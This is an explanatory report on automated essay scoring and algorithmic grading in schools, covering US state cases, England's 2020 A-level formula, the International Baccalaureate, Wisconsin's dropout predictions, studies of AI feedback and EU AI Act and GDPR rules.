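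Subject experts found the answers during the agency's annual review of more than 1.6 million exams, without anyone having to complain, and the state raised the scores without charging a fee. Nine schools and five districts also got better ratings. A list of acceptable spellings is far easier to inspect than a scoring engine, yet more pupils lost marks because of the list than because of the essay errors that districts had caught. The list's errors were also much easier to correct than essay errors, because a human rescore changes only one essay. Once the experts had decided to accept a spelling, the state could apply that decision to every pupil who had typed it.

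### Massachusetts, New Jersey and New Hampshire

Massachusetts had to correct about 1,400 essay scores from its 2025 state tests. According to NBC10 Boston, a third-grade teacher in Lowell discovered the problem that summer when she read her pupils' essays and thought some scores looked wrong. She told her principal, who told the district. An assistant superintendent then read about 1,000 essays and found some that had lost points for no reason she could identify. One had received a zero, though she thought it deserved six out of seven.

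The district alerted the state, whose testing contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored. The state corrected the results in August and notified 145 districts. It attributed the errors to a temporary technical issue, an explanation that gives families very little information about what went wrong.

The state already had people give one in ten machine-scored essays a second reading. If the errors were spread evenly, about 140 of the 1,400 would have been in that sample, among a much larger number of correct scores. Each affected district had fewer than ten wrong scores on average, so a superintendent looking at averages would have seen nothing unusual, but a teacher who knew what her pupils could write had a good chance of noticing. The state also sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems, so Lowell could report this one before the results became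 final.

In spring 2026, New Jersey introduced new adaptive tests for pupils in grades 3 to 10 and a new high school exit exam. State officials said beforehand that AI would score most of the writing, using a system trained on practice tests that people had marked the previous autumn. Under the state's plan, people would mark answers that the system flagged as unusual or borderline. Government Technology reported that the president of the state's largest teachers' union wanted a person to re-mark the writing of any pupil who failed.

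Machines were already scoring most of New Jersey's essays, although the public debate made the change sound sudden. Around 2016, one person and one machine scored each piece of writing, and a second person stepped in if the two scores differed widely. By 2025, a machine alone scored about 90% of the essays. Cambium, which runs the new tests and also worked on those in Texas, assumed in its proposal that people would score 25% of the answers. If the plan held, people scored a larger share in 2026 than the year before. A campaigner for public schools said many parents didn't know that machines scored essays.

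New Hampshire paused machine grading of its state writing tests for a year in 2024. People marked all the tests in grades 3 to 8, for the first time in at least five years, because teachers had helped write new essay questions. Gibson explains in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* that the engine had no marked answers to learn from. Some of the new questions required a story instead of an argument, so marks from the old ones would have been a poor guide. The state planned to use the human marks to train the engine for later years.

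New Hampshire's year of human marking delayed the saving but avoided a risk that Texas accepted. Texas starts each test with an engine trained on trial answers. This produces results faster, but pupils depend on later retraining to correct any mistakes the first version made. A year of human marking is much cheaper in New Hampshire because it has far fewer pupils.

### England's 2020 grades

In March 2020, England cancelled that summer's exams, including A-levels, which most university applicants take at 18. Schools instead sent the exam boards the grade that teachers thought each pupil would have got in each subject, and a list ranking the pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected the grades to be too generous, and they were. Accepting them all would have raised the share of A-level entries with an A or A* from about 25% to about 38% in a year.

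Ofqual therefore used a formula based on each school's past results. The calculation was ordinary arithmetic on grades and rankings. No software analysed pupils' work or was trained to recognise a good essay, although newspapers and politicians called the formula an algorithm and many people still remember it as AI.

Ofqual's technical report, which runs to 319 pages, gives the formula for the share of a school's pupils who should get a particular grade in a subject:

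predicted share = (1 − r) × c + r × (c + q − p)

- c is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years.
- p is the share of those earlier pupils who would have got it if the school had followed the national pattern for pupils with the same earlier exam results.
- q is the same prediction for this year's pupils.
- r is the share of pupils whose earlier exam results Ofqual could find.

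The formula simplifies to c + r × (q − p). It starts with the school's past results, c, and adjusts them by r × (q − p) if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than the pupils before them.

Consider an invented school with 25 pupils taking A-level history. Ofqual has earlier results for 20 of them, so r is 0.8.

| Grade | Past results (c) | Prediction for earlier pupils (p) | Prediction for this year's pupils (q) | Predicted share | Pupils | Teachers' grades |
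|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% | 1 | 1 |
| A | 16% | 15% | 20% | 20% | 5 | 7 |
| B | 32% | 30% | 35% | 36% | 9 | 10 |
| C | 32% | 30% | 25% | 28% | 7 | 6 |
| D | 12% | 15% | 10% | 8% | 2 | 1 |
| E | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% | 1 | 0 |

For grade A, the calculation is 16% + 0.8 × (20% − 15%) = 20%, or five pupils. The exam board then goes down the teachers' ranking. The top pupil gets the A*, the next five get an A, and so on to the last pupil, who gets an E. Compared with the teachers' grades, eight of the 25 pupils go down a grade. (In the real system, a further step adjusted the results so that the national totals came out as planned.)

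The pupil at the bottom of the list got an E, though her teachers expected a D, because about one pupil in 25 had got an E in earlier years. She might have written better essays than the previous year's weakest pupil, but nothing she wrote could affect the calculation. An outstanding pupil at a school that had never had an A* could be denied one for the same reason.

Past percentages are unreliable for very small classes, so Ofqual made an exception. If a school had about five or fewer pupils in a subject, based on current and past numbers, they received their teachers' grades. For groups of between five and 15, the exam board combined the teachers' grades with the formula's. This was statistically sensible but had an unfair effect, because private schools have more small classes and so more of their pupils kept their teachers' generous grades. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage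 points at private schools and by 2 points at state comprehensives.

Ofqual had tested the formula on 2019 exam results. Teachers had not ranked their pupils that year, so Ofqual used the order of the pupils' actual exam marks instead. The test therefore could not measure how many grades would be wrong because teachers had misranked pupils.

Pupils received their A-level grades on 13 August 2020. The formula had lowered 39% of the grades teachers gave, almost 36% by one grade and more than 3% by two or more, and raised about 2%. Pupils protested outside the Department for Education. They could not appeal against their teachers' grade or ranking, and a school could appeal only on narrow grounds, such as an error in the data. A late promise to take account of mock exams caused confusion when Ofqual published the rules for it and withdrew them the same day.

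On 17 August, the government reversed course and gave every pupil the higher of the teachers' grade and the formula's. Scotland had abandoned a similar system six days earlier. The reversal ended the injustice to pupils whom the formula had marked down, but it brought back the inflated and uneven grading that the formula was meant to prevent. About 38% of A-level grades were now an A or A*, and pupils with cautious teachers had lost out to those with generous ones.

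### The International Baccalaureate and Norway

The International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs a diploma for pupils aged 16 to 19 in schools around the world, also cancelled its exams in 2020. On 5 July it issued grades to more than 170,000 pupils. Its formula, which was not AI either, combined coursework marks, teachers' predictions and data about each school's past, including the accuracy of its earlier predictions. Unlike Ofqual, the IB had recent work from every pupil to mark.

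It did not publish the formula. A pupil whose grade was lower than both her coursework mark and her teacher's prediction could guess that her school's record had lowered it, but she couldn't check. Thousands of pupils and parents signed a petition within days.

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, treated the matter as one of personal data. On 7 August, it told the IB that it intended to order the grades corrected. It argued that a grade should reflect a pupil's own achievement, and that a grade that depended on earlier pupils at the same school was unfair and inaccurate. Ten days later, the same day England reversed its policy, the IB announced changes that gave more weight to coursework, which raised many grades and lowered none.

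### Who knew, who could object and who found the error

| Case | What families knew | Who could object | Who found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas essays | A general notice that an engine scores most answers | Districts, or parents willing to risk $50 | Districts that reread essays |
| Texas short answers | The score | Nobody needed to | The state's own experts |
| Massachusetts | Lowell's administrators knew about the AI; many parents probably didn't | Districts, before results were final | A teacher |
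| England | The full formula, from results day | Schools, on narrow grounds | Pupils and teachers, within hours |
| International Baccalaureate | The ingredients but not the formula | Schools, on behalf of pupils | Pupils, within days |

England was the most open about its method and still had the worst failure. Publishing the formula helped outsiders explain what had gone wrong, but only after pupils had received their grades. Ofqual had held a public consultation in the spring, and critics had warned about exceptional pupils at weak schools. Publishing a method protects children only if someone with the power to change it listens to criticism before results go out.

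Formal appeals did little in England. The pupils won because the formula had lowered so many grades on the same morning, and because they could compare each result with the grade their teachers had expected. A scoring engine that misjudges a few essays in each district won't cause mass protests. Correcting those scores depends on somebody like the teacher in Lowell, who had the essays, knew the children and was still reading in the summer holidays.

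## How do wrong or unexplained results affect a child's schooling?

A wrong score affects a child mainly through what people do with it. The school may put her in a different class, or the label on her report may change what she thinks she can do. A mistaken comment may lead her to fix the wrong part of her essay, and her teachers may change their lessons to suit the grading software.

No study seems to have followed children after a machine misgraded them, so estimates of the harm rely on research about test results in general.

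The best of that research compares pupils who scored just above a cut-off with those who scored just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. If the cut-off is 60, children who score 59 and 60 know about the same amount, and on another day they might have swapped scores. If the school then treats them differently and one group does better, the treatment is the likely cause. A one-point scoring error near the cut-off has the same consequences as a point lost by chance, whether a person or a machine made the error. These comparisons can't show what happens to a strong pupil whose essay wrongly gets a zero.

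### Remedial classes

In the mid-2000s, Florida began requiring middle schools to give extra lessons to most pupils who scored below a cut-off on the previous year's state reading or maths test. *The Unintended Consequences of Test-Based Remediation* (Figlio and Özek, 2023) studied sixth-graders in 12 of the state's school districts. Pupils just below the reading cut-off were about 40 percentage points more likely to take a remedial English course than pupils just above it. The remedial pupils had smaller classes and more experienced teachers.

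A score just below the cut-off also made pupils less likely to take advanced courses, even in subjects that the reading test didn't cover.

| Advanced course | Black pupils | White pupils |
|---|---|---|
| English | −17 | −7 |
| Maths | −6 | −1.5 |
| Science | −9 | −3 |
| Social studies | −10 | −3 |

*Change in the likelihood of taking the course, in percentage points, for pupils just below the reading cut-off. Figures from Figlio and Özek.*

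The gap between Black and White pupils remained after the researchers accounted for earlier test scores and school type. The effect on course-taking wore off after the remedial year for White pupils, while for Black pupils it shrank but lasted longer. An error in one reading score can therefore change a child's whole timetable, and the same error may harm a Black child more.

The remedial pupils' test scores rose during the remedial year, but the gain then faded. The researchers found no lasting effect on absences, discipline or high school graduation, so these pupils may not have ended up worse off.

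Özek (2021), in *The Effects of Middle School Remediation on Postsecondary Success*, followed pupils from one large urban district in Florida into college and found long-term benefits. Those who took a remedial English course because of a low score were 2.7 percentage points more likely to enter college and 3.7 points more likely to earn a degree. About 9% of similar pupils who did not take the course earned a degree. Many pupils disappeared from the records before the end of high school, which makes these figures less certain, although Özek found little sign that this had distorted the comparison.

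An unfairly low score can therefore help a child if it brings good extra teaching. The pupils in Özek's study got nearly an extra hour of English a day, in slightly smaller classes and with more effective teachers. Leah's maths program sent her back to last year's fractions but gave her none of these things, so the Florida results don't suggest that this helped her.

Results elsewhere depend on what the extra lessons replace and how well the school runs them. *Spending More of the School Day in Math Class* (Taylor, 2014) studied sixth-graders in Miami-Dade County who had to take a second, remedial maths class. Their scores rose by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. A year after they returned to a single class, up to half the gain had gone, and after two years only a third was left. Stanford's Center for Education Policy Analysis,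 which published the study, said the benefits were probably not worth the lessons pupils missed in other subjects.

Özek also cites studies with more extreme results. In Chicago, a double dose of algebra in ninth grade raised college entry by 10.8 percentage points. In another district, extra reading lessons in sixth grade lowered the test scores of pupils from racial minorities.

A school that learns a score was wrong can still move the child to a different class if the correction arrives in time. In 2025, Texas was still raising essay scores in late July, when many schools had presumably already planned their autumn classes.

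### Advanced classes

Leah's score kept her out of algebra. The closest evidence on cases like hers comes from Wake County, North Carolina, which began using a computer model to place middle school pupils in advanced maths in 2010. According to *Getting to Algebra for All*, the software company SAS built the model, which used pupils' earlier test scores to predict each one's probability of passing the state's algebra exam. The county used that probability to decide who could take the advanced course.

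The rule seems to have made placement fairer. *Middle School Math Acceleration and Equitable Access to 8th Grade Algebra* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2015) found that a pupil's course came to depend less on income and race and more on academic skill. *Early Math Coursework and College Readiness* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2015) estimated that the advanced course raised the probability of taking and passing geometry in ninth grade by more than 30 percentage points, including for Black and Hispanic pupils.

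However, most of the pupils who moved ahead in middle school were no longer ahead by high school, and those who stayed ahead got low grades in their advanced courses. A pupil whom the model wrongly ruled out would have lost a real opportunity, though many of the classmates who got it didn't stay ahead.

A score that is too high can also harm a pupil. Özek cites research from California, where taking algebra early helped high-scoring eighth-graders most in schools with a high cut-off. Several other studies found that pushing pupils ahead in middle school lowered their maths results in high school. A child placed in algebra because of a score that was too high may struggle for a year before anyone looks for the cause.

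### The label on a score

Many state tests turn a score into a label, such as "Proficient". The label adds no information to the score, but it may be the part of the report a family remembers.

Papay, Murnane and Willett (2011), in *How Performance Information Affects Human-Capital Investment Decisions*, tested whether labels matter in themselves. They studied low-income pupils in Massachusetts cities who took the state's maths tests between 2003 and 2007. The state's four labels were Warning or Failing (the lowest), Needs Improvement, Proficient and Advanced. They looked only at cut-offs where the label had no official consequences, and colleges didn't see the labels.

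Tenth-graders whose test scores just earned them the label "Advanced" were 5.1 percentage points more likely to enter college than those who just missed it. Fewer than 60% of the whole group entered college. The effect was larger among pupils who had said before the test that they didn't plan to attend a four-year college. About 49% of them entered college if they just earned the label, compared with 39% if they just missed it. So if scoring errors denied the label to 100 such borderline pupils, we would expect about ten fewer of them to go to college.

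In eighth grade, pupils who just avoided the lowest label were 2.1 percentage points more likely to enter college, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers found no effect on college entry at the other three cut-offs, including both for the Proficient label. Only one of the five results was clear, and it applied only to low-income pupils in cities, so the finding needs support from other studies. Similar comparisons in Michigan, based on 11th-grade tests, found no reliable evidence of a large effect.

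The Massachusetts reports also gave families the exact score and its margin of error. If the label still affected pupils' choices, printing that margin isn't enough to stop people from treating a one-point difference as important. The state could instead report borderline results as borderline, as Smarter Balanced does on some of its shorter tests.

The researchers also used pupils' earlier labels to try to separate encouragement from discouragement. The lowest eighth-grade label seemed to discourage only pupils who had done better on a previous test. At the top of the scale, the better label seemed to encourage pupils who had not earned it before. If that is right, a scoring error may do most harm when it gives a low label to a child who usually does well. The child's teacher is also more likely to notice such an error.

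### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin used its Dropout Early Warning System to predict whether each middle school pupil would finish high school on time. The system used more than 40 pieces of information, including race, family income and test scores, and labelled pupils as low, moderate or high risk. School counsellors used the labels mainly to decide which new high school pupils to look at first.

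In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared eighth-grade predictions for about 215,000 pupils with the pupils' actual outcomes.

| Label | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | about 11% | just under 70% |
| Moderate risk | about 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | about 83% | nearly 97% |

*Figures from Perdomo and colleagues.*

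The system ranked pupils well, since those it labelled high risk were about ten times as likely as low-risk pupils not to graduate on time. But roughly three-quarters of pupils labelled moderate or high risk did graduate on time, partly because the state chose a threshold that labelled a pupil with a predicted 75% chance of graduating as high risk. That threshold is a sensible precaution if the label leads to an offer of tutoring, but if it leads teachers to expect less of the labelled children, it is unfair to most of them.

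The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) summarised the news site's investigation into these false alarms. The state's own analysis had found that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for White pupils, and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils than for White pupils.

Perdomo and colleagues found that non-White pupils were less likely to graduate than White pupils with the same score, so a warning at that score was more likely to be right for a non-White pupil. This finding and the previous one seem to conflict, but they can both be true because there are two ways to count false alarms. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 pupils in each group.

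| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils with a warning | 100 | 500 |
| Of these, graduated anyway | 75 | 325 |
| Share of warnings that were wrong | 75% | 65% |
| All pupils who graduated | 948 | 775 |
| Share of graduates who had a warning | 8% | 42% |

The warnings about group B are more often right than those about the other group. But a child in group B who is going to graduate is five times as likely to get a false warning as a graduating child in the other group, because the system warns about many more children in group B. The third row helps a counsellor decide whether to trust a warning, while the last row shows how likely a pupil who will graduate is to get a false one.

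The scores could also lead counsellors to help the wrong children. Among pupils with an 80% graduation rate, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils around 0.60. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have reached the White pupils first, though both groups needed help equally.

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the warnings helped by comparing pupils just on either side of the high-risk threshold. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise, so the label may have helped a good deal or not at all. The Markup, relying on an early draft, reported that the system had failed to raise graduation rates, but the published figures are too uncertain to establish that. They also give little support to the fear that the label itself drove many pupils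 to drop out.

It is hard to know what the schools did with the warnings. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state did not tell schools how they must respond or systematically record what they did. About two-thirds of districts regularly looked at the predictions.

According to Perdomo and colleagues, a similar system tested in 73 Midwestern schools slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but had no effect on suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced course failures in the same trial.

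Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin didn't need to score each child. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and information about schools and districts was enough to choose pupils just as suitable for help. Giving extra money to those schools would also have avoided labelling individual children. The argument depends on how segregated Wisconsin's schools are, and the researchers warn against applying it to places as different as New York City.

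Some former pupils objected to the labels when journalists told them about the system. Kennise Perry, who had attended schools in Milwaukee and Waukesha, told The Markup that labelling children as high risk meant "you're not even giving them a chance". In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Mia Townsend said she was shocked that an algorithm was using race to predict pupils' futures. These accounts show how people who might have been labelled saw the system, but not whether the labels changed anyone's schooling.

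In October 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the predictions from schools. It told districts it was pausing the system to explore tools that better met the needs of staff and pupils.

### Feedback on writing

A child who doesn't know the reason for a grade, right or wrong, can't tell from it what to practise. Kevin Brown, who heads an association of Texas school administrators, said in Tamez-Robledo's *Is It Fair and Accurate for AI to Grade Standardized Tests?* (2024) that districts were struggling to explain to families how a child could write an essay and get a zero.

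Software can also give children much more feedback than a teacher has time to write. The broadest summary of the evidence is a November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection on AI in education met their standard for testing cause and effect. According to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), only ten of those 52 studies took place in American schools.

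The review's main finding is that pupils tended to learn more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The review is less informative about grading. The 32 studies added since March cover only AI that generates text or other content, not traditional scoring engines. No study of children misgraded by a machine appears in the findings, but one could exist outside the review's scope.

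In the most relevant trial, conducted in German secondary schools (Meyer and colleagues, 2026), some pupils got comments on their writing from an AI and others from teachers. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in how well they revised their work or how well they wrote afterwards. Pupils found the AI's comments more useful and motivating. These results are encouraging for pupils who would otherwise wait weeks for comments, although getting comments sooner made no difference to the writing in this trial.

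Pupils can improve a draft without learning to write better. In a trial at an American university, teaching assistants who saw an AI's suggestions gave nearly twice as much feedback in the same time. Their students made better revisions but didn't do significantly better on a later test. The same could happen to a schoolchild who follows a list of corrections without understanding them.

These trials measured the average effect of AI feedback across good and bad comments. A system can help most pupils and still mislead a few. If an LLM tells Leah to add evidence that is already in her essay, she may waste an evening or cut a good paragraph to make room. To measure that harm, researchers would have to look separately at pupils who got wrong comments.

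AI can also help teachers notice who needs attention. The Stanford review describes a trial in American schools in which teachers received AI summaries of their pupils' assignments, including common gaps and the names of pupils who needed support. Pupils became more likely to start and finish their work, but average class scores didn't improve.

### Adaptive practice

The best recent trial of adaptive practice in the Stanford review involved 770 high school students in a five-month programming course in Taiwan (Chung and colleagues, 2026). All of them used the same AI tutor. For some, software chose the order of the practice problems based on how they had been working, while the others got the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. On a final test without AI, the students with the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, roughly the difference between the 50th and 56th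 percentiles. Beginners and students at lower-ranked schools gained the most.

Because both groups had the same tutor, the trial isolates the benefit of choosing problems for each student. The choices were presumably sometimes wrong, but on average they were better than giving everyone the same sequence. A school that worries about a program like Leah's should therefore compare it with what it would do instead, since a fixed course also gives many children work that is too easy or too hard.

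The rule that decides when a pupil can advance can matter as much as the tutor. In a trial with American middle school pupils (Oreopoulos and colleagues, 2026), adding an AI tutor to a maths program improved results on the practised material only when pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before advancing. A later test showed no statistically significant improvement overall.

Chatbots have also created a new source of error in these programs. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) examined an adaptive maths platform used in American schools and colleges. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on text problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. They then did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests. If a program counts copied answers as evidence of knowledge, it will overestimate what those students know and move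 them on too soon. The study didn't measure that effect. A short supervised test could correct the estimate before it led to unsuitable lessons.

### Does machine scoring make writing formulaic?

Critics of machine scoring expect schools to teach whatever writing scores well. Brown told Tamez-Robledo that if a machine can grade a piece of writing, the test "might incentivize machine-like writing". He said pupils could benefit from an original voice under an earlier Texas marking scheme. Chris Rozunick, a Texas Education Agency official, denied that the scoring engine could score only formulaic writing and said it didn't penalise pupils for unusual answers.

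Neither of them gave measurements of what happened in classrooms. Williamson lists gaming and a narrowing of what exams assess among the risks that exam bodies should investigate, but does not say that either has already happened.

The critics are right only if engines reward formulaic writing more than human markers do, teachers change their lessons in response, and pupils' writing becomes more formulaic as a result. Some evidence supports the first condition, such as the high marks that older engines gave to nonsense. But an engine that overrates nonsense in an experiment doesn't necessarily reward competent but formulaic essays more than a human marker would.

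Formulaic essays in Texas have causes other than the engine. Teachers were drilling pupils in five-paragraph essays long before machines marked them, because human markers working quickly from a rubric also reward a clear, familiar structure. The state's new written questions and marking rules could also have changed how teachers prepare pupils. According to Tamez-Robledo, many teachers learned about the engine only from the news, so they could hardly have adapted their lessons to it before then.

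Machine scoring could improve the teaching of writing. A state that can mark millions of essays cheaply can afford to set more of them, which gives schools a reason to have pupils practise writing instead of multiple-choice questions. Nobody seems to have tested this expectation in Texas either.

Researchers could collect ordinary classroom essays from before and after a state starts using a scoring engine, and compare them with essays from a state that keeps human markers. They would need writing that the engine never scored, since pupils may write to a formula in the exam and differently for their own teacher.

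### Trust and motivation

The evidence that children try less hard for a machine than for a teacher who knows them is weaker than intuition suggests.

The most direct test involved adults (Morris and Maes, 2026). The researchers gave everyone the same feedback but told some people that it came from a person and others that it came from AI. People seemed to engage more with feedback labelled as human, but the differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the chance that one of the many outcomes they compared would differ by luck.

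In the German trial, pupils rated the AI's comments as more motivating than their teachers' comments, which suggests that children don't always dislike feedback from a machine. But they may react differently to a grade that counts than to a comment on a draft.

In a trial in Türkiye (Sungu and colleagues, 2026), secondary teachers who received a general AI assistant used it mainly to produce teaching materials, which they hardly revised. Their pupils lost some motivation and confidence, but not because they knew about the AI, as nobody had told them their teachers were using it. Test scores didn't change overall, but they fell among pupils whose teachers had already been less effective before the trial.

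The researchers think the teachers may have handed too much of their work to AI without adapting the results to their classes, but the trial can't confirm this. If they are right, not telling pupils about the AI wouldn't protect their motivation, because pupils respond to the quality of what they receive. A teacher who pastes an LLM's comments under 30 essays without reading them could harm motivation in the same way, although this trial didn't test grading.

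Clay Robison of the Texas State Teachers Association told Tamez-Robledo that he expected the surprise introduction of the engine to deepen existing mistrust of the tests, which his union already wanted to abolish. A fairer way to measure the effect on trust would be to give pupils identical scores and comments, tell a random half that a machine had produced them, and record who revised their work, asked for a review or gave up.

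## What does the law require?

Three bodies of law apply to a machine-scored essay. AI law regulates the software and the people who use it. Data protection law covers decisions about a person and the records used to make them. Education law usually determines who can change a mark. The EU has the most detailed AI law, but its main rules for schools don't apply until December 2027.

### Which school software the EU calls high-risk

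The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and places most of its demands on "high-risk" systems. A school may use a high-risk system, but both the company that makes it (the provider) and the school or exam body that uses it (the deployer) take on duties. Limante (2026), in *AI in Education*, reproduces the Act's list of high-risk uses in education: deciding admission or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person will receive, and watching for cheating in tests. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring as an example.

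The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would classify software as high-risk if it does summative assessment, meaning it grades work that counts towards a final result. This includes a test during the year that feeds into the final grade. Software that only gives feedback along the way, known as formative assessment, would not be high-risk, and the draft puts adaptive learning systems in this group.

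The draft classes tools used to place pupils as high-risk. This includes a tool that tests pupils and recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class, even though teachers can overrule it. The draft excludes a tool that suggests courses based on interests pupils have entered themselves, because the school doesn't use it to place anyone.

Under the draft, whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, and human oversight is a duty that comes with the high-risk category. A provider therefore can't avoid the category by adding a teacher's approval. For example, an LLM product sold for marking end-of-year essays is high-risk even if a teacher confirms every score.

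The Act exempts some minor tasks. The draft's examples include software that averages grades a teacher has already given, checks an exam paper for ambiguous wording, or flags a teacher who suddenly marks more harshly than before. The last example resembles using AI to check human marking, but it covers only software that compares finished marks with earlier patterns and passes any discrepancies to a person, who must review them properly. A scoring engine that proposes its own mark as a second marker would probably still be high-risk. No exemption applies if the system profiles pupils, which means using personal data to judge or predict something about them, such as their ability.

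General chatbots fit this scheme badly because a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider gives it, and a chatbot's provider may never mention grading. Article 25 of the Act partly addresses this by placing the provider's duties on anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A school that told its staff to set final grades with a general chatbot could therefore take on obligations written for software companies. The legal position is much less clear when a teacher uses a chatbot this way on her own initiative.

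### One maths program, used in different ways

Suppose a European school bought the maths program that sent Leah back to last year's fractions.

| Use of the program | Status under the draft |
|---|---|
| It chooses Leah's next task, and nobody uses its data for grades | Not high-risk |
| It writes end-of-unit reports, which her teacher uses to set her term grade | High-risk |
| It recommends to the school whether she should take algebra | High-risk |
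| Leah chooses to use it at home, and it leads to no certificate | Not high-risk |

*Worked out from examples in the European Commission's draft.*

The second row closely follows an example in the draft, a learning assistant that mainly supports formative assessment but becomes high-risk because its reports inform grades. The same software could fall in either of the first two rows, depending on how the teacher uses a report at the end of term. The provider can't see that use when it classifies the product before selling it. A provider also has a commercial reason to write "for practice only" in the manual and leave the school to deal with the consequences of any other use.

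The first row is harder to defend. The Commission leaves out adaptive systems because they generally don't make final decisions about a pupil's education. No single task makes such a decision, but a spring spent on old lessons helped keep Leah out of algebra, even though nobody used the program to grade her.

The Act's wording also counts against the exclusion. The Act covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", which is almost exactly what an adaptive learning system does. The draft omits these words from its list of high-risk uses and argues that "evaluate learning outcomes" refers to summative assessment.

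The Commission has a reasonable argument. The Act is meant for systems that can affect the course of a person's life, and a broad reading would put a times-table game under the same rules as a national exam. Distinguishing programs that reorder exercises from programs that can hold a pupil back a whole unit would avoid that result and still cover Leah's case, but the draft doesn't make this distinction.

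A court could reject the Commission's reading. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a software company's guide, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission doesn't appear to have published one by early December.

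### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk rules for education were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. One reason was a lack of technical standards, which would give providers a recognised way to show that they comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By that month, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality.

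The rules generally apply to systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. State schools and public exam bodies probably count as public authorities, but many private schools probably don't, so a private school could keep using an unchanged system indefinitely. A pupil who started at a state school in September 2026, aged 12, could be nearly 16 before the rules covered a system the school already had.

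Since February 2025, EU law has barred schools from using AI to infer pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An adaptive program therefore can't use a webcam to guess whether a child is bored and choose her next task accordingly.

### Oversight, notice and explanation

Once the rules apply, the provider will have to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. According to *Article 14* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

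The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the duties of a school or exam body:

- It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.
- It must monitor the system, and suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.
- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.
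- It must tell people that they are subject to the system, even if the system only assists with a decision.

Under the duty to inform people, Leah would have learned that an LLM suggested her 3, provided the essay counted towards her grade. The period for keeping logs is short for a school dispute. If a system recommended a placement in May, the school could delete the log in November, when the pupil might just be realising that the course is wrong for her.

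The Act's treatment of automation bias may not achieve much. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that making people aware of the bias is not enough, because software design and working conditions also contribute to it. The experiment in which sceptical Greek teachers left much of an obvious error in place supports their argument. Neither article of the Act sets a minimum time for reading an essay or requires reviewers to choose a score before seeing the machine's.

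The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation when a school or exam body bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

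An exam body could probably meet this duty by explaining that an engine gave the essay 3 out of 6, that nobody read it, and that the pass mark was 4. It probably wouldn't have to trace every calculation in a neural network. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. By that standard, a family would also need to know why the essay got a 3. Article 86 itself doesn't entitle them to a second marking.

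It isn't clear whether a family can use this right yet. The postponement covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets out the duties above, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, which has applied since August 2026. A school could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so it has nothing to explain. The family could reply that the Act already lists the systems this right covers.

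### Decisions without real human involvement

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It covers simple formulas as well as AI, so Norway's data protection authority could use it against the International Baccalaureate's 2020 grades.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are lawful only if the person explicitly consents, they are necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The regulation's preamble says these decisions should not concern a child, but it guides interpretation and doesn't create a ban by itself.

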